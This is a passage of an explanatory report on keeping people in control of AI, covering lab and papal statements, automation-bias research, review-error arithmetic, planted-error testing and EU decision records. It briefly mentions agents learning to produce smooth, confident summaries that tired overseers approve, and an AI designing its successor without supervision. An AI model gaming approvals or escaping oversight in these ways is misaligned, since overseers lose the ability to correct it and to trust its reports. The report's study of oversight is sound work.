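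Five days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

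Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight possible next words or word fragments. Perplexity would give labs a common scale, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can stop a model. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more relevant to human oversight. They don't specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

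### Three statements about control

Pope Leo XIV demanded on 30 October that people always exercise effective, responsible and well-informed oversight of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. This is stricter than UNESCO's "as a rule" because "always" leaves no exceptions, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. The Pope also warned that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He told researchers that the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions to put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

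OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the October revision. A model should normally treat a person's instructions as the best guide to what that person values, but OpenAI sets limits that users can't change, and the model remains subject to human oversight. As models become more capable, OpenAI wants them to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

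Microsoft is more concerned with the power to stop a machine. THE Journal describes the company's draft code of conduct in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if it can finish it only by getting around a rule. Microsoft puts human control ahead of the model's capability and independence. At the time of the article, the company had not yet used the draft in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

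Suppose a prison service uses an AI agent to decide which inmates to release early. The agent runs unattended, as the service wants, and shuts down whenever someone tells it to. That would seem to satisfy Microsoft's main demands and follow the customer's intent, as OpenAI asks. The Pope would object unless informed people actually oversaw the releases. All three endorse human control, but the companies mostly describe how an AI should treat the people it works for, while the Pope asks what those people owe to everyone else.

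### What people may sign away

Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to software that drives a car safely, and the executives all say they oppose government by AI. The disagreement is about decisions between those two extremes. Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. The Pope wants governments to move towards banning such weapons. More accurate targeting wouldn't settle their disagreement, because Amodei is weighing the danger of losing a war and the Pope thinks a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill.

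How easily people can take a decision back from a machine matters as much as what type of decision it is. A city that lets software time its traffic lights can return to fixed timings next week, but a government that lets AI run its tax system for 20 years may have no officials left who know how to do the work, even if it keeps the legal right to take it back. Such a handover could happen without anyone voting for it, through hundreds of sensible decisions to automate one more task, so Amodei's line between tasks and governance may be hard to maintain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science.

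The hardest question is whether people can delegate the authority to delegate. John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature couldn't, because the people had given it power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". By his reasoning, a parliament may let an algorithm assess taxes under rules that parliament can change, but it may not let an algorithm decide who makes the rules. Alexander's proposal openly allows the second. A defender could answer that Locke was worried about rulers who betray the people's trust, and that an AI with the right aims wouldn't. But that answer depends on having judged the AI's aims correctly, and people born after the handover would have had no part in that judgment.

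An AI that designs its successor without supervision raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The people who approved the original system never approved its successor, and they may know very little about the successor's goals.

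## Do human overseers catch the errors of automated systems?

The reasons for keeping people in charge count for little in practice if those people don't notice when the machine is wrong. The EU AI Act describes fairly exactly what the overseers of a high-risk system should be able to do, so it makes a convenient standard for judging the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Its fourth paragraph lists five abilities:

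- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

The developer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, developers have until 2 December 2027 before the high-risk rules apply to a list of uses that includes critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 before they apply to AI inside regulated products.

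### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a plant because they think operators are slow and unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that are too difficult to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system and monitoring it are both hard. Someone who takes over needs practised skills and a good idea of what has been going on, but an operator who has spent months watching has had little practice and may have lost track. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than before. As for monitoring, Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. And if the company bought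 the machine because it decides better or faster than people, nobody can check each decision as it is made, so the operator can only judge whether the results look plausible. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

Later studies support both parts of the argument. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone overseeing an AI system that is nearly always right is also looking for something rare.

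The evidence on skill comes partly from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations that doctors did without the AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time in the months afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Still, Bainbridge would have predicted a drop, and this one appeared within months.

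*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. An agent's user is supposed to follow its plan, its choice of tools and the tools' results while doing their own work, but all of this appears faster than anyone can read. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after a while the user approves without looking. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites on lost skills concerns people who use AI for writing or analysis. Nobody seems to have followed a group of professional overseers for several years to see how the work affects them.

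### Errors that nobody points out

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students and a simple flight simulator. Students who had only gauges responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events. Other students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag those same events, they caught only 59 per cent, although the gauges showed everything they needed.

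Language models produce work that looks finished, which may make omission errors more likely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. The last two contained a silent mistake, where the code passed the check but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew from the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

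Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. Most of those who failed did not realise it: in 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. This matters for the second ability in Article 14, because people who are unaware of a lapse have no reason to correct for it. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught.

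Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Successful participants took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, but presumably spent some of that time repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who judged overseers by how busy they looked could easily favour the less effective ones.

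The 39 per cent shouldn't be taken as a general rate, since success on individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. It may also overstate how many mistakes overseers catch, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a mistake, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would miss more if mistakes were rare. On the other hand, professionals responsible for their own company's code probably know it better and care more about it than volunteers in a laboratory do.

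Even doctors trained in AI can be misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the doctors with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the trial tested how doctors respond to bad advice, and a better model would give them less practice at spotting it.

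Experience offers some protection against missing an automated system's errors, but even experienced people can miss many of them. In Thomas Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

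### Explanations, overrides and stop buttons

An explanation may not help people interpret an output correctly, though developers often hope it will. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three steps, in which the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and understand what it means. An explanation can supply information but also direct attention away from the fault, as the accurate explanation of the chlorine dose could at the waterworks.

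In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied on the model more when it explained its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An agent's plan can mislead people in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

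It is easier to let people override an automated system than to ensure that they override it in the right cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined bail decisions in a large American court system where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better. A court that knew which judges did better could keep the benefit of overrides without most of the harm, but it would first have to measure how well each judge's overrides turned out.

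Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did fairly well at catching the errors of a tool that scored the risk to a child. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could judge a case without the score because they had information from the call and from county records.

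There is less evidence about stopping a system. Dissanayake's participants readily recognised a faulty result when a failed check flagged it, so a stop button is probably most useful alongside a reliable alarm. What counts as "a safe state" also needs thought beforehand. Stopping a conveyor belt is generally safe, but stopping a chlorine pump sends untreated water to the taps, and an agent that halts halfway through a series of payments may leave the accounts in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

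Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He found that the vast majority of the evidence from earlier research of this kind suggested that people could not provide the protection these policies expected. He also found that the policies could create a false sense of security, leading agencies to adopt faulty algorithms because a person would be checking them, and making vendors and officials less accountable.

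Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it, before adopting it. The Pennsylvania case shows that some agencies could pass such a test. The test is also stricter than Article 14, which a developer could arguably satisfy with good screens, clear instructions and a working stop button, without measuring how many errors overseers catch.

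### Where people and AI did better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations (a unit that makes different tasks comparable) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of people or AI did better alone.

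The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who know birds can apparently tell when to ignore the AI, while people who are poor at spotting fake reviews are also poor at judging the AI's answers.

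Combinations of people and AI did worse when choosing between options than when creating something, such as text or images, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Adding an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference.

These results don't settle the case against human oversight. In most of the experiments, a person received advice and then decided, but an overseer may only need to step in occasionally. Average accuracy also gives a rare disaster the same weight as any other mistake. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious goals for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where person and machine together do better than either alone. The experiments mainly show that synergy is hard to achieve. A power company could reasonably keep an operator to take over when the system fails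 without expecting synergy.

One very large trial in Swedish breast screening did achieve something close to synergy, by using AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, an AI system scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, two read the riskiest, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. Among nearly 106,000 women, radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers. They did 44 per cent fewer readings, with almost no increase in false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the radiologists clearly weren't just approving the system's output.

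### When review adds errors

Most of the experiments on silent errors measure how many mistakes people catch. Reviewers also change correct outputs, and when a system is accurate, this can matter more than how many mistakes they catch.

A reviewer who seems reasonably careful can still increase the number of errors. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer checks every output, corrects half the errors, and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs. This removes 100 errors but adds 294, so the total rises from 200 to 394.

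To find when review helps, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For each output, review removes *e* × *c* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. It reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is the same as *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

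With an error rate of 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only about 17 times as likely. To meet this condition, a reviewer who catches half the errors would have to overturn fewer than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

The same reviewer could be useful with a less accurate system. If 10 per cent of outputs were wrong, review would cut the errors from 1,000 to 770. This reviewer breaks even at an error rate of *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 5.7 per cent. If the developer lowers the error rate below that point and the utility keeps the same review procedure, review will add more errors than it removes, and nobody will notice unless someone counts the incorrect overrides.

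Errors often differ in how much harm they do, so they shouldn't all count equally. Refusing a correct chlorine dose may cause a short delay, while letting a bad dose through may make people ill. If an error that the reviewer catches would have done *w* times as much harm as one that the reviewer adds, the condition becomes *w* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the example, review is worthwhile once *w* exceeds 2.94. A hospital might therefore sensibly keep a reviewer who lowers its overall accuracy, provided it has compared the harms and isn't just assuming that review helps.

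The formula also holds only if a reviewer who changes a wrong output replaces it with the right one. A reviewer who changes a dose from 2.4 milligrams to 2.1, when the right dose was 1.5, has caught the error, but the dose is still too high.

### Training and feedback

Laws mention training more often than any other remedy, and its results are mixed. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues used their flight simulator again and trained some participants specifically about automation bias. Those participants made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. This makes sense because a warning about bad advice gives people a reason to check the advice, but doesn't tell them where to look when the system gives none. Qazi's doctors had also had training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

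Skill at the underlying task may matter more than knowledge of AI. In the coding study, programming ability predicted success, but experience with agents didn't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI, which would help preserve their skill.

Feedback also looks promising. After participants in the coding study saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent in the remaining three. Practice with the software could account for some of the improvement, but the result lends some support to an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to read, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. People may also need feedback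 to adapt, and many overseers never learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to give the people who oversee a high-risk system training, authority and "the necessary support". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has relaxed a more general duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

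### Time, authority and a second person

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how time pressure affected people overseeing an AI system that graded student tests. In four workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists took on this role. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops didn't measure how many grading errors people found, so they don't show whether selective checking works better.

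Too many alerts can also lead people to ignore a system that is right. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied computer reminders shown to primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder dropped by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during the same patient's visit. A utility that adds an alarm after a missed error could therefore make its operators less attentive to all its alarms.

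There is little direct experimental evidence on overseers' authority, but the Pennsylvania call workers had enough authority to disagree with their tool. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers shouldn't benefit personally when an output is approved, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume. An operator with written permission to refuse a dose still has little authority if they lose a bonus for every delay.

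For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This requirement has exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers it disproportionate. Separate verification is important because crews of two in Skitka's study missed just as many problems as people working alone. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

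A second person may be more useful for checking the first reviewer's changes. In the earlier example, the reviewer changes 394 outputs, of which only 100 were wrong. Suppose a colleague checks only those 394 changes and judges each correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the first reviewer. The colleague would keep 90 of the 100 real corrections and reverse all but about 29 of the 294 mistaken changes. The first reviewer had raised total errors to 394, and the colleague's check would reduce them to 139.

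### Planting known errors

An organisation can test which errors its overseers catch by giving them some outputs that it knows are wrong. Airports have done this for years by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing people who oversee AI agents in the same way, and giving anyone who misses too many errors a break, a change of duties or retraining.

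An organisation can estimate *c* by planting errors. Estimating it any other way is very hard, because nobody knows how many real errors the operators missed. The estimate will be rough. If an operator catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. To estimate *f*, the organisation also has to recheck a sample of the outputs that operators changed.

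Planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then missed fewer rare targets. But the practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, which can also produce more false alarms, so an organisation would need to track both misses and false alarms.

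The effect may not last long. In the coding study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, and overall there was no difference in how often participants caught silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, an annual test would do very little to keep operators attentive.

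Testing operators with planted errors also raises practical objections. Software at the waterworks must remove a planted dose before it reaches the pump, even if the operator approves it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse, and that any measure becomes less reliable once people work to satisfy it. Staff will probably accept planted errors more readily if missing one leads to a rest break rather than a disciplinary hearing.

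### Choosing what to review

Given the condition for useful review, people probably help more when they check the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the system in the example flags 1,000 doubtful outputs that contain 150 of the 200 errors. The error rate in that group is 15 per cent, well above the reviewer's break-even point. The same reviewer would correct 75 of those errors and introduce about 26 new ones.

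| Arrangement for 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer checks everything | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| A colleague rechecks every change | 90 | 29 | 139 |
| One reviewer checks the 1,000 most doubtful | 75 | 26 | 151 |

The figures are invented, but the Swedish screening trial used much the same logic. This approach misses the 50 errors among the 9,000 outputs that the system labels safe and nobody checks. A system can be wrong even when its confidence is high, as with the dirty chlorine sensor, so it is worth having people check a random sample of those outputs too.

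The risk of an action depends partly on whether an error can be reversed. Someone can correct a wrongly renamed file the next day, but nobody can undo the harm from a poisoned water supply. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to specify in advance which actions an agent may take without approval, so that people save their attention for decisions that need judgment. The Singapore principle on human oversight also ties approval to risk and reversibility, and it lets a deployer relax the requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible but limited, because an agent proves its reliability on ordinary tasks, and a record of 5,000 correct file changes is little evidence of how it will handle an unusual payment.

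People who use agents are already moving in this direction. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when to check, or they may run into more problems. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), 17 experienced developers described setting limits and planning the task with the agent before it acted, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result. Interviews can't show whether this prevented errors, but planning at the start at least uses a person's attention before it fades.

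### Letting AI help with the checking

When an agent produces more than anyone can read, AI will have to do some of the reviewing. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. The model found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

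An automatic check can also make people less careful. In the coding study, every silent defect had passed an automatic check, and many participants did no further checking, although the instructions included a warning about its limits. A display that reads "basic tests passed; unusual cases not tested" might help more than a green tick, but the study didn't compare the two.

Another approach is to make people think before they see an AI's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions of this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which participants made a decision first. Participants using these designs followed wrong recommendations less often than those who simply received a recommendation with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for a company that sells software on how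 pleasant it is to use. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents will learn to produce more smooth, confident summaries, because tired people approve them.

AI reviewers are most useful when their mistakes differ from those of the system they review. Two models from the same developer, trained on similar data, may well miss the same errors. At a waterworks, a second model that relies on the same dirty sensor will get the same false reading as the first, so a technician with a hand-held chlorine meter would be a better check.

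## What makes an automated decision reviewable?

Even the best-trained overseers miss some errors, and the people affected may not learn of a mistake until weeks later. Finding out what went wrong then depends on records that the organisation should have started keeping long before.

### From commissioning to investigation

Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision into four stages. In commissioning, managers define the problem, assess what harm a system might do, and buy the system. In model building, developers collect and clean data, then train and test the model. The third stage, decision-making, covers installing the system, using it and acting on the results. In investigation, the organisation discloses its records and auditors examine the system. Other accounts of machine learning tend to start with data collection and stop once the system is running, so they leave out many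 of the choices people make.

Many of the records therefore concern people's choices. A developer who can't measure whether a student will succeed may use school grades as a substitute, and should write down that choice and why they made it. A manager who buys a system should make sure the contract requires the supplier to provide information later. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how a computer had calculated rental subsidies and got no answer, because the system was a supplier's protected intellectual property.

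They also want organisations to record what staff actually do, which often differs from the official procedure. A manual might tell employees to read every file when in practice they open one in ten.

Cobbe and colleagues want an organisation to work out who may have to explain each step and to whom, and to keep records of it that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to that audience. Records are often missing because nobody realised that anyone would need them, a problem they call "unwitting opacity".

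### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, Elena asks a bank for a €12,000 loan. The bank buys credit scores from an agency, whose model estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay. Elena's estimate is 9.1 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 8 per cent. An employee with authority to override the system sees a red "decline" message and confirms it after 40 seconds. The bank's letter gives the reason as "insufficient credit history". In fact, Elena paid off a car loan two years ago, but the agency's file still lists it as unpaid.

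| Record | What it contains here | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Income, address history, an unpaid car loan | Whether the model had the right facts about Elena |
| Model version | Version 4.2, which the agency replaced a week later | Whether the same model would give the same score again |
| Threshold | 8 per cent, down from 10 per cent the month before | Whether the bank applied the same rule to everyone |
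| Output | 9.1 per cent | Whether the score led to the refusal, or the employee overrode a good score |
| What the employee saw and did | A red message with no list of debts; confirmed in 40 seconds | Whether a person really considered the application |
| Reasons given | "Insufficient credit history" | Whether the bank's explanation matches what happened |

A gap in the records can also lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion. Without the model version, they might run Elena's application through the current model, get 7.6 per cent, and suspect that someone had altered her score. Without the history of the threshold, they might see that a man with a score of 9.5 per cent got a loan the month before and suspect discrimination. Without a record of what the employee's screen showed, they might believe the bank if it claimed that the employee had weighed the case, when the employee had no way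 of noticing the car loan.

All six records together wouldn't explain why the bank lowered its threshold. The reviewer needs the minutes of the meeting where managers decided this. As with the dirty chlorine sensor, the reviewer also needs evidence from outside the system, such as a receipt from the car lender.

### Proof that the bank followed its own rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes technical methods that would reveal, for example, whether a bank had rewritten its records after a complaint. The aim is "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation fixes its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and then applies it consistently. Anyone with the rule and the inputs should be able to reproduce each decision, and nobody with an interest in the result should control any random choices.

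Their first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank's software calculates a short code from the scoring rule, and the bank publishes the code, from which nobody can work out the rule. If a court later orders the bank to reveal the rule and a matching digital key, anyone can check that the code was made from that rule. If the bank had since changed the threshold from 8 to 10 per cent, the check would fail.

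The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The bank makes commitments to its rule, Elena's data and the outcome, then publishes a proof that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. Elena can verify this without seeing the rule, and she can compare commitments to check that the bank used the same rule for other applicants. The bank could also prove that her score would have been the same if she were a man.

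Kroll and colleagues use the US Diversity Visa Lottery as a case study. It offers 50,000 immigrants a year permanent residence, and some applicants suspect that the government picks its favourites. Winners may face reprisals from people who think they won by secretly helping the United States. Publishing the software wouldn't let anyone check the draw, because the software uses fresh random numbers each time it runs. Software can be written to calculate all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, called a seed. If no interested party controls the seed, outsiders can rerun the lottery and check the winners.

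These methods wouldn't have helped Elena much. The proof would correctly show that the bank's rule, applied to the data in her file, led to a refusal, but the file listed a debt she had already paid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that following a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule. Their proof also covers only what a computer calculates, so it could verify the score but not the employee's decision to confirm the refusal.

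Cobbe and colleagues' records cover the employee and the managers too, but an investigator has to trust that nobody has changed them. The two approaches can be combined fairly well. If the bank published a commitment to each record when it was created, an investigator could detect any later changes. Commitments are much easier to build into a new system than to add to an old one, and Kroll and colleagues note that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

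### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk include assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and help developers and deployers monitor how it performs.

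The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for loans, so a bank could plausibly argue that logging times, scores, model versions and error messages is enough, although those records wouldn't show what the employee saw.

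*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs don't satisfy the Act when people and AI make high-risk decisions together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when someone exercises oversight, and who owns the final decision. This seems sensible, but it rests on one interpretation of a rule that won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Technical standards may eventually settle what a log must contain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

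The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes safety systems in critical infrastructure, so a household that received badly dosed water couldn't rely on it.

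Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Elena would first look to the GDPR. Article 86 also has no start date of its own. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk credit systems take effect later. A bank and a borrower could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the right already exists.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to reconsider anything, so a bank could clearly explain why it refused Elena and leave the refusal in place.

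### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU Court of Justice has dealt with credit scores in two GDPR cases. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

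In December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the borrower could be left without an explanation of her score. The agency wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court left the German judges to decide whether national law allowed this kind of scoring, and it did not rule on SCHUFA's claim to secrecy.

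The court also didn't specify what a good explanation contains. In his non-binding opinion to the court, Advocate General Pikamäe had read the GDPR as requiring sufficiently detailed explanations of both the method and the reasons for a particular result, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

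The court ruled that a company can't withhold an explanation simply by declaring its method a trade secret, and that national law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Together, the rulings would help Elena considerably. If the bank relies strongly on the agency's scores, the agency can't avoid its duties by pointing out that a bank employee pressed the button. It would have to tell her which data it used and how they affected her score, which would probably reveal the car loan. But the agency may not know the bank's threshold, so she would have to ask the bank for that.

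### True explanations that miss the mistake

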